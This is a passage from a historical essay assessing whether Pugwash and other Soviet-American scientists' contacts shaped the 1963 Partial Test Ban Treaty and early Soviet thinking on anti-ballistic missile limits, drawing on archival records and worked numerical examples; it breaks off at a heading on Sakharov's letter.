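People remember Pugwash for the treaties that followed it, so they tend to study those treaties. A successful case can show how scientists might influence policy, but estimating how often talks succeed also requires cases in which the government ignored the scientists' arguments, as happened several times under Brezhnev.

Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* is the most thorough attempt at such a comparison. It follows Soviet policy on nuclear testing, missile defence and conventional forces under Khrushchev, Brezhnev and Gorbachev, and into the Yeltsin years. Evangelista chose cases with and without activists working across borders, with leaders who were and were not open to change, and with both moderate and hard-line results. He concludes that activists were sometimes crucial in encouraging moderation, because they brought information and ideas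 into a closed society. This is stronger evidence than a list of treaties, but the cases are few, and the leaders differed in many ways besides their contact with scientists.

The effect of the talks is especially hard to separate from other causes of policy change because some of those causes also made the talks possible. In his 2023 lecture, Evangelista lists several reasons for Soviet and American restraint, including rough equality in nuclear forces, the cost of the arms race, memories of the Second World War and fear of nuclear war. A government that feared war had a reason both to sign treaties and to let its scientists travel, so meetings and treaties could increase in the same years even if the meetings had no effect. Events such as the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 could also harm both at once.

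The content of an agreement can help separate these causes. Fear of war and the cost of weapons explain why leaders wanted some agreement, but not why they chose the terms they did. Haas argues that epistemic communities can help explain such details, which theories based on state power mostly leave unexplained. The case for scientists' influence is stronger if a treaty contains an unusual provision that they had proposed earlier and that neither cost nor fear would explain. This test does not work when the scientists only supported something that governments were already discussing.

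Leaders' existing motives also limit how much credit the scientists can receive. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that leaders would have accepted a limit on some weapon with a probability of 0.7 without the scientists' advice and 0.9 with it, and that the advice never put anyone off. If they did accept, the chance that the advice made the difference is 0.2 divided by 0.9, or about 0.22. If the advice had instead raised the probability from 0.1 to 0.3, that chance would be 0.2 divided by 0.3, or about 0.67. Scientists are more likely to get the result they want from leaders who already favour it, but it is then harder to show that their advice made the difference.

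## Did scientists' contacts help to bring about the 1963 test ban?

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left underground tests legal, largely because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to check for secret ones. Pugwash scientists worked on that problem, and a proposal they made in September 1962 reached both Khrushchev and Kennedy within weeks. It changed what Khrushchev offered, but the treaty did not include it.

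### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

A nuclear explosion deep underground releases no fallout, so a distant country can detect it only by the waves it sends through the rock. The fastest of these, the P-wave, travels through the Earth much as sound travels through air. If enough stations record when it arrives, seismologists can work out where it started.

Detecting a tremor was easier than telling whether an explosion or an earthquake had caused it. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, so the ground should first move up at every distant station. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slip past each other, and the ground first moves up at some stations and down at others. In the late 1950s this "first motion" was the only way of telling the two apart that both sides' experts accepted. With small explosions, however, background noise often hid the first movement. Earthquakes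 were also common. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, a history of the technical side of the talks, estimate that about ten a day produced waves as strong as those from Rainier, the first fully contained underground test, which the United States carried out in September 1957 with a yield of 1.7 kilotons (equal to 1,700 tons of TNT).

In 1959 Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, described a way to hide an underground nuclear test. If a bomb explodes in a large enough cavity, the surrounding rock gives slightly and springs back instead of being crushed, so much less of the energy becomes seismic waves. Latter calculated that this "decoupling" could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300.

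The magnitude scale shows why this alarmed people. Each whole step on the scale means waves ten times larger. American seismologists then estimated the magnitude *m* of an underground explosion of *Y* kilotons as:

m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y

A 20-kiloton bomb therefore had a magnitude of about 4.8. Weakening its signal by a factor of 300 would lower that by log 300, or about 2.5, to 2.3. The same seismologists thought that even a dense world network could reliably detect events only down to about magnitude 4. If Latter was right, a state could secretly test a bomb larger than the one dropped on Hiroshima.

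The factor of 300 was the theoretical maximum by which decoupling could weaken signals. An American government panel under Lloyd Berkner thought a factor of ten more likely, and experiments with chemical explosives in 1960 confirmed the principle but found a factor below 300. Digging the cavity was also difficult. By 1965 an American project had spent more than $3.2 million without starting to build one for a nuclear explosion of only 100 tons. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*, call the claims exaggerated. They are physicists who worked for a full test ban in the 1980s, which may have influenced their view, but the experiments support it. In March 1963 an Air Force seismologist, Carl Romney, was still telling Congress that decoupling could weaken signals by a factor of 200.

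### The Conference of Experts

In March 1958, nine days after finishing a large series of tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, this put political pressure on the American government. President Eisenhower proposed that experts first study how to monitor a ban, and the Conference of Experts opened in Geneva on 1 July. The scientists there were official delegates, so this was not a Pugwash meeting. The Soviet side expected a treaty to follow and sent a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, while the Americans thought the aim was to find out whether a treaty was feasible.

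The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events of one kiloton or more would take about 650. William Penney, the head of the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, and on 21 August both sides recommended a system based on it. Penney expected it to identify 90% of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the rest, which the Soviet side estimated at 20 a year and the Americans at 100. The experts could not agree on who would order these visits. The West wanted an inspection of every suspicious event, while the Soviet Union wanted a commission, in which every member had a veto, to decide each case.

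The three nuclear powers began treaty talks on 31 October 1958, and a moratorium on testing followed. In January 1959 the chief American delegate told Tsarapkin, his Soviet counterpart, about data from new tests in Nevada. The data meant that, for an explosion of a given size, there might be ten to fifteen times as many similar earthquakes as the experts had assumed. The Soviet delegates refused to consider the data, arguing that the instruments differed from those the experts had specified. When the Americans also presented decoupling, a way of muffling an underground explosion, the Soviet delegates asked why a country that wanted a treaty would spend money on ways to cheat.

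The moratorium ended on 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union began its largest series of tests so far.

### The quarrel over inspections

The United States wanted the number of inspections to depend on how many events the instruments could not identify. The Soviet Union regarded inspectors as likely spies and treated the number as a political matter. Time's *Test Ban Chronology* dates the first Soviet offer, of three inspections a year, to August 1960. Moscow withdrew the offer in November 1961.

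| Date | American position: inspections a year in the Soviet Union | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| August 1962 | Fewer than 12 to 20 | None |
| Autumn 1962 | 8 to 10 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 to 3 |
| March 1963 | 7 | 2 to 3 |

The number of inspections Washington demanded fell partly because the science improved. Better records cut the estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4 from 600 a year to 170. The Federation of American Scientists' *Progress in Nuclear Test Detection* (1963) reports that witnesses told Congress the national networks could definitely identify 20 of these and would get some evidence on 75, leaving another 75 unidentified. The Soviet negotiator Nikolai Fedorenko, however, argued that Washington would not have halved its quota if the old one had had any foundation, according to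 the *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian.

Fedorenko had a point, but the Soviet number had no technical basis either. With 75 unidentified events a year, seven inspections chosen at random would cover 9% of them and three would cover 4%. Inspectors would have done better than chance, because location and intelligence reports would have ruled out many events. Even so, the difference between seven and three was small compared with the uncertainty about what the instruments could do, which suggests that politics kept the sides apart as much as seismology did.

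Seismic detection was also more promising than the negotiators knew. In 1959 Romney told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would look like five-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales put the true figure at about zero. Seismologists later learned to distinguish earthquakes from explosions by comparing the P-wave with the slower surface waves, which are much stronger in earthquakes than in explosions with similar P-waves. The first large study of this method appeared in June 1963, too late to affect the talks.

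### The black box proposal

Automatic stations looked like a way around the dispute. The Berkner panel had already recommended unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake zones in March 1959. The American chemist Linus Pauling suggested a different solution in a letter of December 1961, now in the archives of Oregon State University (1961). He urged Khrushchev to invite Western seismologists to work with their Soviet colleagues.

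At the tenth Pugwash conference, held in London from 3 to 7 September 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists proposed sealed, unstaffed stations that would record tremors on the territory of the nuclear powers. Though soon known as "black boxes", the stations would have been large underground vaults, which international staff would open on periodic visits.

The seal addressed an old Western worry. In 1958 Western experts had pointed out that anyone who switched a few wires at a station could reverse the first motion on its records and make an explosion look like an earthquake, so they were unwilling to rely on Soviet-run stations. The Soviet government did not want foreigners living at posts on its territory. A sealed box would need neither Soviet operators nor resident foreigners.

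On 28 September 1962, three weeks after the conference, Khrushchev asked Kennedy whether he had noticed the suggestion (*Khrushchev to Kennedy*, 1962). He described it as "a sort of mechanical control without men" and accepted it. He offered two or three stations in the Soviet areas with the most earthquakes, and others near the borders. He still maintained that each country's own instruments were good enough, and said he made the offer only to remove American doubts. He added that the American scientists in London had approved the idea, and that he had heard they were "very prominent ones".

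Kennedy discussed the letter the next day with Charles Bohlen and Llewellyn Thompson, both former ambassadors to Moscow. In the White House recording transcribed by Naftali, Zelikow and colleagues in *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962*, Bohlen asks whether Khrushchev has ever offered such stations before, and Thompson appears to think not. Thompson saw some value in stations that sent their readings by radio, because if one went silent, that would be a warning. Bohlen objected that no reading could distinguish certain natural events from a nuclear test, so someone had to inspect the site.

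Kennedy replied in October, in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, that the Pugwash suggestions were interesting and deserved work. But he wanted many more than two or three stations, as well as inspections.

The proposal's origin was soon in dispute. Khrushchev credited two British scientists, Penney and the geophysicist Edward Bullard. Kennedy did the same in October, but in December he wrote that his advisers had described it to him as a Soviet proposal. Russell mentioned the proposal in a letter to the *New York Times*, and Kissinger challenged him. The Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 117635* (2014) summarises Rotblat's letter to the newspaper that December, in which he said that Russell was right and offered to settle the matter from Pugwash's records.

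### Why the black boxes did not lead to a full ban

The proposal made some progress in the autumn. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, said that the West was "only too anxious" to use the boxes if they could help, according to a November newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. The Soviet Union formally proposed them at the disarmament talks in Geneva, named three possible sites and said that foreign staff could help to install the boxes. On 19 December Khrushchev also accepted two or three inspections a year.

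Khrushchev thought he was meeting an American offer, because he believed that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet deputy foreign minister that Washington might accept between two and four on-site inspections a year. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that Dean said he had mentioned only eight to ten.

In his letter, Kennedy also objected that all three proposed sites were outside the areas with the most earthquakes. Stations there would help to detect tremors but would do less to show which were earthquakes. He wanted several stations near Kamchatka, on the Pacific coast, and several near Tashkent, in Central Asia. He added that the American scientists who signed the statement in London had spoken only for themselves, and that none was a seismologist. Khrushchev agreed in January to move two of the stations.

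American and Soviet representatives then held ten private meetings between 14 and 31 January 1963, with British diplomats joining later. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the meetings records that they exchanged lists of sites and measurements of background noise. The Americans thought as few as seven automatic stations might be enough, but the Soviet side would not accept more than three and ended the talks. The Office of the Historian's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* reports that in February a Soviet official read out a memorandum from Khrushchev that limited the number of stations to two or three and the number of inspections to two or three, by invitation only.

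More stations would have reduced the number of unidentified earthquakes but not eliminated it. Witnesses told Congress that the boxes would improve identification by 15% to 60%. If that range applied to the 75 unidentified earthquakes, 30 to 64 a year would still have been in doubt. The United States therefore wanted the boxes in addition to inspections, while the Soviet Union had first offered them as a replacement.

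The Senate was another obstacle. Senator Thomas Dodd argued in March 1963 that methods of hiding tests had advanced faster than methods of detecting them. Richards and Zavales think that a comprehensive treaty would probably have lacked the necessary support in Congress even if the two governments had agreed on the number of inspections.

The Pugwash statement may also have misled Khrushchev. "So it appears that the scientists are already in agreement," he wrote in September, and he concluded that governments could now move quickly. The Americans in London were well known, but they had not discussed the proposal with responsible officials. Scientists meeting privately could put forward ideas that their governments had not approved, but a foreign leader could mistake these for his rival's position.

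### The treaty of August 1963

On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev announced that he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. He had offered such a treaty the previous September, but only if everyone also stopped underground tests for up to five years while talks on them continued, a condition he now dropped.

Talks between the three powers opened in Moscow on 15 July. The American delegation tried once more for a comprehensive ban and asked if its seismologist, Frank Press, could meet Soviet colleagues. The Soviet side replied that they were all away or otherwise unavailable. After a few days the negotiators turned to a partial ban and agreed on a text by 25 July. The foreign ministers signed it on 5 August, and the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. It came into force on 10 October.

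The treaty provided for no monitoring stations, inspections or control organisation, because each side could detect tests above ground with its own instruments. It greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow weapons development. Over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests. The superpowers did not agree to limit the size of their underground tests until 1974, and a comprehensive ban followed only in 1996, ten years after American and Soviet scientists set up joint seismic stations.

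The treaty's text was almost identical to a draft that the United States and Britain had presented in Geneva on 27 August 1962, a week before the London Pugwash conference. Eisenhower had proposed a ban limited to the atmosphere and the oceans in April 1959. The treaty's main compromise, to ban the tests that were easy to detect and leave out the rest, was therefore an official idea years before the black boxes were proposed.

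### Other causes

Public alarm over fallout best explains the treaty's terms. More nuclear tests took place in 1962 than in any other year. That spring, radioactivity rose around the world, and several scientists warned about radioactive iodine in milk. In an October message to Khrushchev, Kennedy gave fallout as the reason a treaty covering only tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater would be "a great step forward". Scientists had done much to cause this alarm, but mostly in public, through petitions and broadcasts, rather than in private talks with Soviet colleagues.

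The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made both leaders more willing to compromise. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the crisis quotes Khrushchev's message of 28 October, in which he asked to continue discussing nuclear weapons and disarmament. In his December letter, he called a test ban "a far simpler question" than Cuba. The crisis probably helped to bring back his offer of inspections, but it cannot explain why he accepted the black boxes, because he had done so a month before the crisis. It also does not easily explain the delay until July 1963.

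The quarrel between Moscow and Beijing fits that timing better. China was preparing its own bomb and opposed any test ban that would leave the existing nuclear powers with their arsenals. While Khrushchev still hoped to repair the alliance, signing such a treaty with the West would have put that at risk. Soviet and Chinese party delegations met in Moscow in July 1963 and failed to settle their differences, while the test ban talks in the same city succeeded. Khrushchev had announced his new position before the Chinese talks collapsed, but relations were already very bad. The quarrel explains why he had less to lose by signing, but not what he wanted from the treaty.

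Norman Cousins, the magazine editor behind the Dartmouth Conferences, is the best example of a private contact that may have mattered. He visited Khrushchev in December 1962, carrying messages from Pope John XXIII and Kennedy, and again in April 1963. By Cousins's account, Khrushchev complained in April that he had persuaded his ministers to accept three inspections because he believed the Americans would agree, and had then looked foolish when they asked for eight. Cousins passed on Kennedy's assurance that there had been an honest misunderstanding. Back in Washington, he urged the president to make a dramatic gesture. On 10 June, in a speech at American University, Kennedy called for a new attitude to the Soviet Union and announced the Moscow talks.

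Unlike the scientists in London, Cousins carried a message from Kennedy and met Khrushchev. But much of the story comes from Cousins himself, and Kennedy had other reasons for the speech, including Macmillan's long-standing pressure for a test ban. Cousins was not a scientist and contributed nothing to the technical dispute. If his visits helped, they are evidence for the value of private diplomacy in general rather than of Pugwash.

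### Do the four links hold?

The first link holds for the black boxes, since American experts had recommended unmanned stations in 1959. The second link is uncertain. Soviet scientists signed the London statement, but if Kennedy's advisers were right that the proposal was Soviet, nobody on the Soviet side needed persuading. The Soviet delegates might also have arrived with permission to support it.

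The evidence for the third link is strong, and unusually direct for a claim about Pugwash. Khrushchev named the conference, described the idea and discussed who had supported it, all within three weeks.

The fourth link holds only for the Soviet negotiating position. For almost a year before September 1962, Khrushchev had rejected any international monitoring on Soviet soil. The Pugwash proposal gave him a form of monitoring he could accept, and probably led him to offer it sooner than he otherwise would have. The offer was a real change of policy, but it failed, and the treaty needed no seismic stations.

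The treaty appears on the list that Millionshchikov drew up for the Soviet Academy in 1972, and Evangelista includes "restraints on nuclear testing" among the successes and partial successes of scientists and activists who worked across the Cold War divide. Partial success is a fair description of the test ban. The contacts may have helped in a general way, by keeping verification under discussion and showing each government that the other's scientists took it seriously. But fallout, the missile crisis and the break with China gave both leaders strong reasons to accept a partial ban, and their officials had already drafted one. Without Pugwash, the two governments would probably have signed a very similar treaty at about the same time.

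## How did the case against missile defence reach Soviet scientists?

In 1964 American scientists began to argue to their Soviet colleagues that both countries should give up anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), interceptors meant to destroy incoming warheads. The Soviet scientists rejected the idea at first, but by the end of 1967 they had agreed to study limits on ABMs. Americans who knew them later said the talks had changed the minds of two of the most senior, Mikhail Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich.

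### The American argument

The American scientists thought a missile defence could make war more likely, although it can only hit missiles that another country has fired. A defence is more effective against weakened retaliation after a first strike than against a full attack, so it undermines deterrence.

Suppose two rivals have 1,000 warheads each, and a first strike by either would leave the other with 200. Without defences, all 200 would arrive in retaliation. If each side had a defence that could stop 150 warheads, the number arriving in a full first strike would fall by only 15%, from 1,000 to 850, but the number arriving in retaliation would fall by 75%, from 200 to 50. The defence would therefore be most useful to the side that attacked first.

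A country that fears a first strike can build more warheads. For 200 to get through its rival's defences again, 350 must survive the strike. If one in five survives, the country needs 350 ÷ 0.2 = 1,750 warheads, which is 750 more than before. Its rival sees that the new warheads could also be used in a first strike, and builds 750 of its own.

| | No defences | Both sides have defences | Both also build up to 1,750 warheads |
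|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads arriving in a full first strike | 1,000 | 850 | 1,600 |
| Warheads the victim has left | 200 | 200 | 350 |
| Warheads arriving in retaliation | 200 | 50 | 200 |

This buildup is the threat to arms race stability. It returns each side's capacity to retaliate to its original level, but each has paid for 750 more warheads and a first strike would do far more damage.

The threat to crisis stability is less obvious. A country that strikes first instead of second spares itself 800 warheads, whether there are no defences (1,000 minus 200) or both sides have them (850 minus 50). But defences reduce the retaliation it must still expect from 200 warheads to 50. A leader who thinks war is coming anyway may find that bearable, and his rival, knowing this, has more reason to fire early. The argument is much weaker if 50 hydrogen bombs would deter anyone whom 200 would deter.

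In *Arms Control Physics* (1989), the physicist Frank von Hippel summarised the Americans' 1964 argument that ABMs would not work against a determined adversary and that deploying them would stimulate an arms race. Even an ineffective defence could have this effect, because neither side could be sure how well the other's defence would work, so each planned for the worst. If the defence in the example could stop only 30 warheads, 170 would get through without any build-up, but a rival who feared that it could stop 150 would still build the extra 750.

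A defence placed around missile sites would instead strengthen retaliation. If it saved another 150 of the victim's warheads from the first strike, 350 would survive. The Americans therefore thought this kind of defence might deserve separate treatment, though some doubted that anyone could reliably tell it from a defence of cities.

American strategists and scientists had developed the case against missile defence at home, as Adler describes, rather than in their meetings with Soviet colleagues. It was still new in January 1964. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's former science adviser, later recalled that the Americans were then just beginning to assess the effect of ABMs. Wiesner and Jack Ruina, an electrical engineer who had worked on defence research, advised the US government against ABMs, but in 1967 the government decided to build a small system.

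### Why Soviet scientists disagreed

The best source on the Soviet objections is *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' confidential record of a meeting in Moscow in December 1967. At the meeting, Millionshchikov recalled that Ruina had argued in 1964 for a ban on defensive systems, and that the Soviet side had opposed it without even thinking it necessary to analyse the proposal. He said that memories of the destruction of the Second World War were too vivid, and that a ban on defences alone was something "we could not put to our own public let alone to ourselves".

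Aleksandr Shchukin, a radio engineer and lieutenant general, argued that improving defences was perfectly moral at every level of armament. Anatoly Blagonravov, an aerospace engineer, asked the Americans to imagine a screen in the atmosphere that would stop every missile. He said everybody would consider that a good thing, although he accepted that no existing defence was complete.

Soviet military planning made the American argument even stranger. In the early 1960s the armed forces still planned to strike first once they believed an American attack was coming. A general with such a plan would want a missile defence because it would stop much of the retaliation from the surviving American forces, which was exactly what worried the Americans.

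The balance of forces also gave Soviet scientists reason to be suspicious. The United States had many more long-range missiles in 1964, so a ban on defences alone would have left the Soviet Union facing a larger force with no defence against it. The historian Vladimir Khvostov, a former adviser to the Foreign Ministry, reminded the Americans that Soviet proposals had always covered offensive and defensive weapons together.

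In 1962 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, gave the Americans an opening when he suggested at the United Nations that both sides keep a small number of missiles while they disarmed. Soviet participants called this force a "minimum umbrella", and Wiesner called it a minimum deterrent. Pugwash (1964) claimed in its July newsletter that discussions at its conferences had inspired the proposal, though it had an interest in taking credit.

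An ABM system would be most disruptive when missiles were few. If each side kept only 200 missiles, a defence that could stop 150 would cancel three-quarters of the other side's deterrent, even if none had been destroyed in a first strike. Anyone who favoured keeping only a small deterrent therefore had a particular reason to worry about ABMs.

### From Udaipur to Cambridge

American scientists presented their case against missile defence at the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964. Khvostov recalled that they wanted to deal with defences separately from offensive weapons, which the Soviet participants would not accept. According to Evangelista, Millionshchikov was deeply sceptical at that point.

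The Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group (SADS) gave the two sides more time to talk. Kubbig's *Communicators in the Cold War* (1996) traces the proposal for such a group to the 1960 Pugwash conference in Moscow. *RG XXI-B*, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' catalogue of the group's American papers, dates the first efforts to organise the group to 1961. Paul Doty, the Harvard chemist, was chairman by 1963, when the Ford Foundation agreed to pay for the work. That June he and Marshall Shulman, another member of the group, went to Moscow. Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, secured the Academy's cooperation.

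The first SADS meeting took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 7 to 20 June 1964. It was informal and off the record, and covered international tension, the spread of nuclear weapons and missile defence. Millionshchikov's paper for the meeting discussed the "most rational ways" of reaching general and complete disarmament, which was established Soviet policy. But over two weeks, participants could return to an objection after thinking about it overnight.

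Contact then became irregular. Millionshchikov visited Cambridge in February 1965. The catalogue's historical note dates the next SADS meeting to 29 March 1965, in Moscow, but its list of folders suggests a later, smaller meeting. The Americans were still preparing in late April, and Doty and the Cornell chemist Franklin Long were in Moscow on 10 and 11 June. Long took part in another meeting there a year later. By then Soviet scientists could attend Pugwash conferences more easily, and the American committee decided to leave most of the dialogue to Pugwash. In April 1967 Long and two colleagues talked with Millionshchikov again.

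Meanwhile the subject had become urgent. The Department of Defense's *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966), a December draft memorandum for President Johnson, reports that the Soviet Union had started to deploy an ABM system around Moscow. In September 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, announced a "thin" system, meant mainly to stop a small Chinese attack. In a letter to Millionshchikov that December, Doty (1967) warned that politics and technology were driving both countries into a new round of the arms race.

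### Moscow, December 1967

Before they left for Moscow, the American group met officials from the State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Washington had already proposed official talks on strategic weapons and was waiting for an answer. The *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967) record that almost all the group thought the most useful result of their trip would be Soviet acceptance of the proposal. Doty told the Soviet participants on the first day that his colleagues' views on the strategic balance were close to the administration's, but that they spoke as individuals.

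Seven Americans and ten Soviet participants met at the House of Scientists from 28 to 30 December. Doty came with Wiesner, Long, Ruina, the defence analyst George Rathjens, Henry Kissinger and the group's secretary, Benjamin Brown. Millionshchikov led the Soviet side, which included Artsimovich, Shchukin, Blagonravov, Khvostov, the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa and Georgi Arbatov, director of a new institute for the study of the United States. Other Soviet officials came and went, sitting silently at the back. The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* identifies one as a colonel general from the General Staff and another as a KGB colonel.

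Americans had earlier proposed to ban missile defences, while Soviet representatives preferred to limit offensive and defensive weapons together. Wiesner acknowledged this difference in a memorandum and, as an opening concession from the American side, accepted the Soviet preference as the practical problem to discuss. Khvostov called this very different from what he had heard at Udaipur. Millionshchikov noted "a certain shift" in his American colleagues' views and said he was very satisfied with it.

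Doty argued for secure second-strike forces on both sides. He said that each side judged the other's plans conservatively and often overreacted. Ruina compared the arms race to a ratchet that could only move forward. He explained that American engineers were putting several warheads on one missile to get through defences, and that Soviet ABM work had encouraged this. He admitted that such missiles could also do more damage, so the other side might take them for a first-strike force. He added that Soviet policy made it harder for Americans to oppose ABMs, because they could not easily argue that only the Soviet Union should build them.

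Shchukin asked whether the Americans were really saying that ABMs had caused the move to multiple warheads, because he disagreed. Rathjens answered that it was happening, and that the new Poseidon submarine missile and land-based missiles with several warheads were the American response to ABMs, even if an overreaction. Blagonravov replied that engineers would go on improving the range, accuracy, power and reliability of missiles whatever the other side did about defence. But he conceded that defences could affect how many missiles a country built, which was the main point of the arms race argument.

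Kapitsa said the Americans had for years praised their Polaris submarines as an invulnerable second-strike weapon, and asked why they objected to Soviet mobile missiles on land. Rathjens said that an observer could count submarines while they were under construction, but could not easily see mobile missiles. Kapitsa's question suggests that he understood the idea of a second strike well enough to use it in an argument.

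The participants spent the second day on Vietnam and returned to missiles on the third. Millionshchikov had put "ways of reducing ABM systems and keeping them thin" on the agenda. Wiesner asked whether he really wanted to discuss this, and Millionshchikov said yes. Doty then asked whether ABMs would block reductions by creating so much uncertainty that nobody could trust a minimum umbrella. Artsimovich replied that the Soviet side did not distinguish between thin and thick defences, and that perhaps those who had introduced the distinction should have given it some thought.

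Nobody managed to define a thin system. Wiesner could imagine an agreement if defences stayed obviously small compared with offensive forces, and Kapitsa suggested calling such a defence a "mini-system". Shchukin objected that a defence too weak to affect the balance would be a cobweb that stopped nothing. He also thought a system aimed at third countries would be ambiguous, because its owner's main rival could not be sure of its purpose. Millionshchikov remarked that since no defence could be completely thick, all of them were relatively thin.

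The two sides agreed on a list of questions for further study. The first was whether they could find acceptable limits on ABM defences, and another was whether both countries could agree to have only a second-strike capability. Millionshchikov thought it too early to send the questions to his government. He said that if he recommended them to a Soviet leader, the leader would examine him like a student, and he did not yet have the answers.

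### Did Millionshchikov and Artsimovich change their minds?

Evangelista gives the most specific account of Millionshchikov's change of mind. Two American scientists who knew him remembered him as sceptical in January 1964 and more sympathetic later that year, and they credited the change to informal meetings in between. This fits the date of the Cambridge meeting. But other sources describe Millionshchikov's views differently, and the two Americans had supported the position he supposedly adopted, so they may have mistaken politeness or interest for agreement.

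In an interview published by Russian Peace and Democracy, *Joseph Rotblat (Pugwash), 1994* (1994), Rotblat also linked Millionshchikov to the Soviet Union's willingness to join the ABM Treaty. He knew Millionshchikov well through Pugwash, but he was speaking thirty years after the first arguments about ABMs, and he dated Millionshchikov's death to 1982 instead of May 1973. That mistake is a reason not to rely on his memory for the order of events, though it does not disprove the story.

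The evidence for Artsimovich is thinner. Von Hippel wrote in 1989 that both men had helped to bring their government round to the American position. The reference list published with his Physics Today article gives one source for this, a 1984 footnote by Raymond Garthoff. Garthoff was at the State Department in 1967 and took part in the Washington meeting with Doty's group, but he was not at the Moscow meeting that month. A footnote written some twenty years after the Cambridge talks also can't establish when Artsimovich changed his mind or who persuaded him. Artsimovich died in March 1973, and by the time these accounts appeared neither man could be asked about them.

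The Moscow record is better evidence because it dates from the time of the meeting. Millionshchikov said there that in 1964 the Soviet side had dismissed limits on defences without analysing them. In 1967 he put such limits on the agenda himself. However, he did not endorse Ruina's proposal to ban defences alone. It was the Americans who changed their position on whether to treat defences separately, and he welcomed the change. The record is an American summary rather than a transcript, and Millionshchikov was speaking in front of a general and a KGB officer, so he may have been more open in private. Artsimovich's only recorded remark on ABMs at the meeting neither supports nor contradicts the claim that he had been won over.

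Millionshchikov might have changed his position without the Americans' help. By 1967 both countries had decided to deploy ABMs, the United States was developing multiple warheads in response, and Washington had proposed official talks. He may also have been following instructions, though Evangelista reports an incident suggesting that the Soviet group as a whole was not. At a 1967 conference, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on ABMs, and a military official from the same delegation argued against them. Delegates with a single set of orders would probably not have disagreed in front of foreigners.

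Evangelista found that some Soviet critics of ABMs had never attended Pugwash. They had reached their view through American publications and their own reflection, but they were unusually independent. American articles mostly discussed what ABMs would mean for American security, whereas at Pugwash meetings a sceptical Soviet scientist could ask what a limit would do for his own country, and ask again a year later if the first answer had not satisfied him.

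## Did Soviet scientists change their government's mind about missile defence?

In June 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told President Johnson that offensive weapons caused far more of the world's tension than missile defences did. Less than five years later his government signed a treaty that gave up almost all missile defence. Some of the Soviet scientists who had discussed missile defence with Americans since 1964 had access to the leaders who approved the treaty. There is little direct evidence that the scientists used this access to argue against missile defence, and the leaders had other reasons to sign.

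### Kosygin at Glassboro

When Washington proposed talks on missile defence, Moscow's first answer was cautious. The Soviet diplomat Nazarkin (2024) recalls in his memoir, *Об СНВ. Об Африке. О жизни. Воспоминания дипломата*, that Moscow welcomed the idea but wanted to reduce offensive weapons at the same time, and to treat both as part of general and complete disarmament. In plain language, he writes, this meant thanks, but not yet. During the first half of 1967 the Soviet side dropped the link to general disarmament, which made practical talks possible.

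Early that year Kosygin also discussed ABMs with British ministers, according to a record published by the National Security Archive (1967). He said that he fully understood the technicalities and the cost. Prime Minister Harold Wilson told him that new defensive weapons led to new offensive ones and would be another dangerous step in the arms race. Kosygin replied that if everyone scrapped their ABM plans, the money would be available for offensive weapons.

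On 23 June Kosygin met Johnson at a college in Glassboro, New Jersey. Over lunch the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, explained why both countries should limit missile defences. The National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability during Middle Cold War* (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused" by the talk. According to Time's article on the summit, *Foreign Relations*, Foreign Minister Gromyko answered that the Soviet Union needed ABMs to protect itself from American missiles.

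Kosygin comes across as less dismissive in the American record of what he said. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*, a summary that Benjamin Read probably compiled in February 1968, reports that Kosygin would agree with McNamara if they considered "the entire complex of the arms race", offensive weapons included. McNamara said that he had meant both kinds all along. Kosygin also complained that McNamara had taken a commercial approach in a recent speech by calling offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones. On 25 June Johnson pressed him for a time and place for talks, but Kosygin saw no real prospects while the Vietnam War continued and the Middle East remained unsettled.

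Kosygin's position was therefore closer to the American one than the story of his bafflement suggests. He did not refuse to limit ABMs, but he wanted offensive weapons included, as the Soviet scientists did, and he doubted that the Americans wanted the same. The misunderstanding lasted into August, when Llewellyn Thompson, by then the US ambassador in Moscow, discussed it with his Soviet counterpart, Anatoly Dobrynin. In a letter published by the National Security Archive, Thompson reported telling Dobrynin that the United States was not trying to freeze an advantage. Dobrynin promised to raise the matter with Kosygin.

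By the time of the Glassboro summit, American scientists had been making their case against missile defence to Soviet colleagues for three years. Nothing Kosygin said there suggests that he had accepted it, though a premier has reasons to defend his country's weapons in front of a rival, whatever he thinks of them.

### Sakharov's letter

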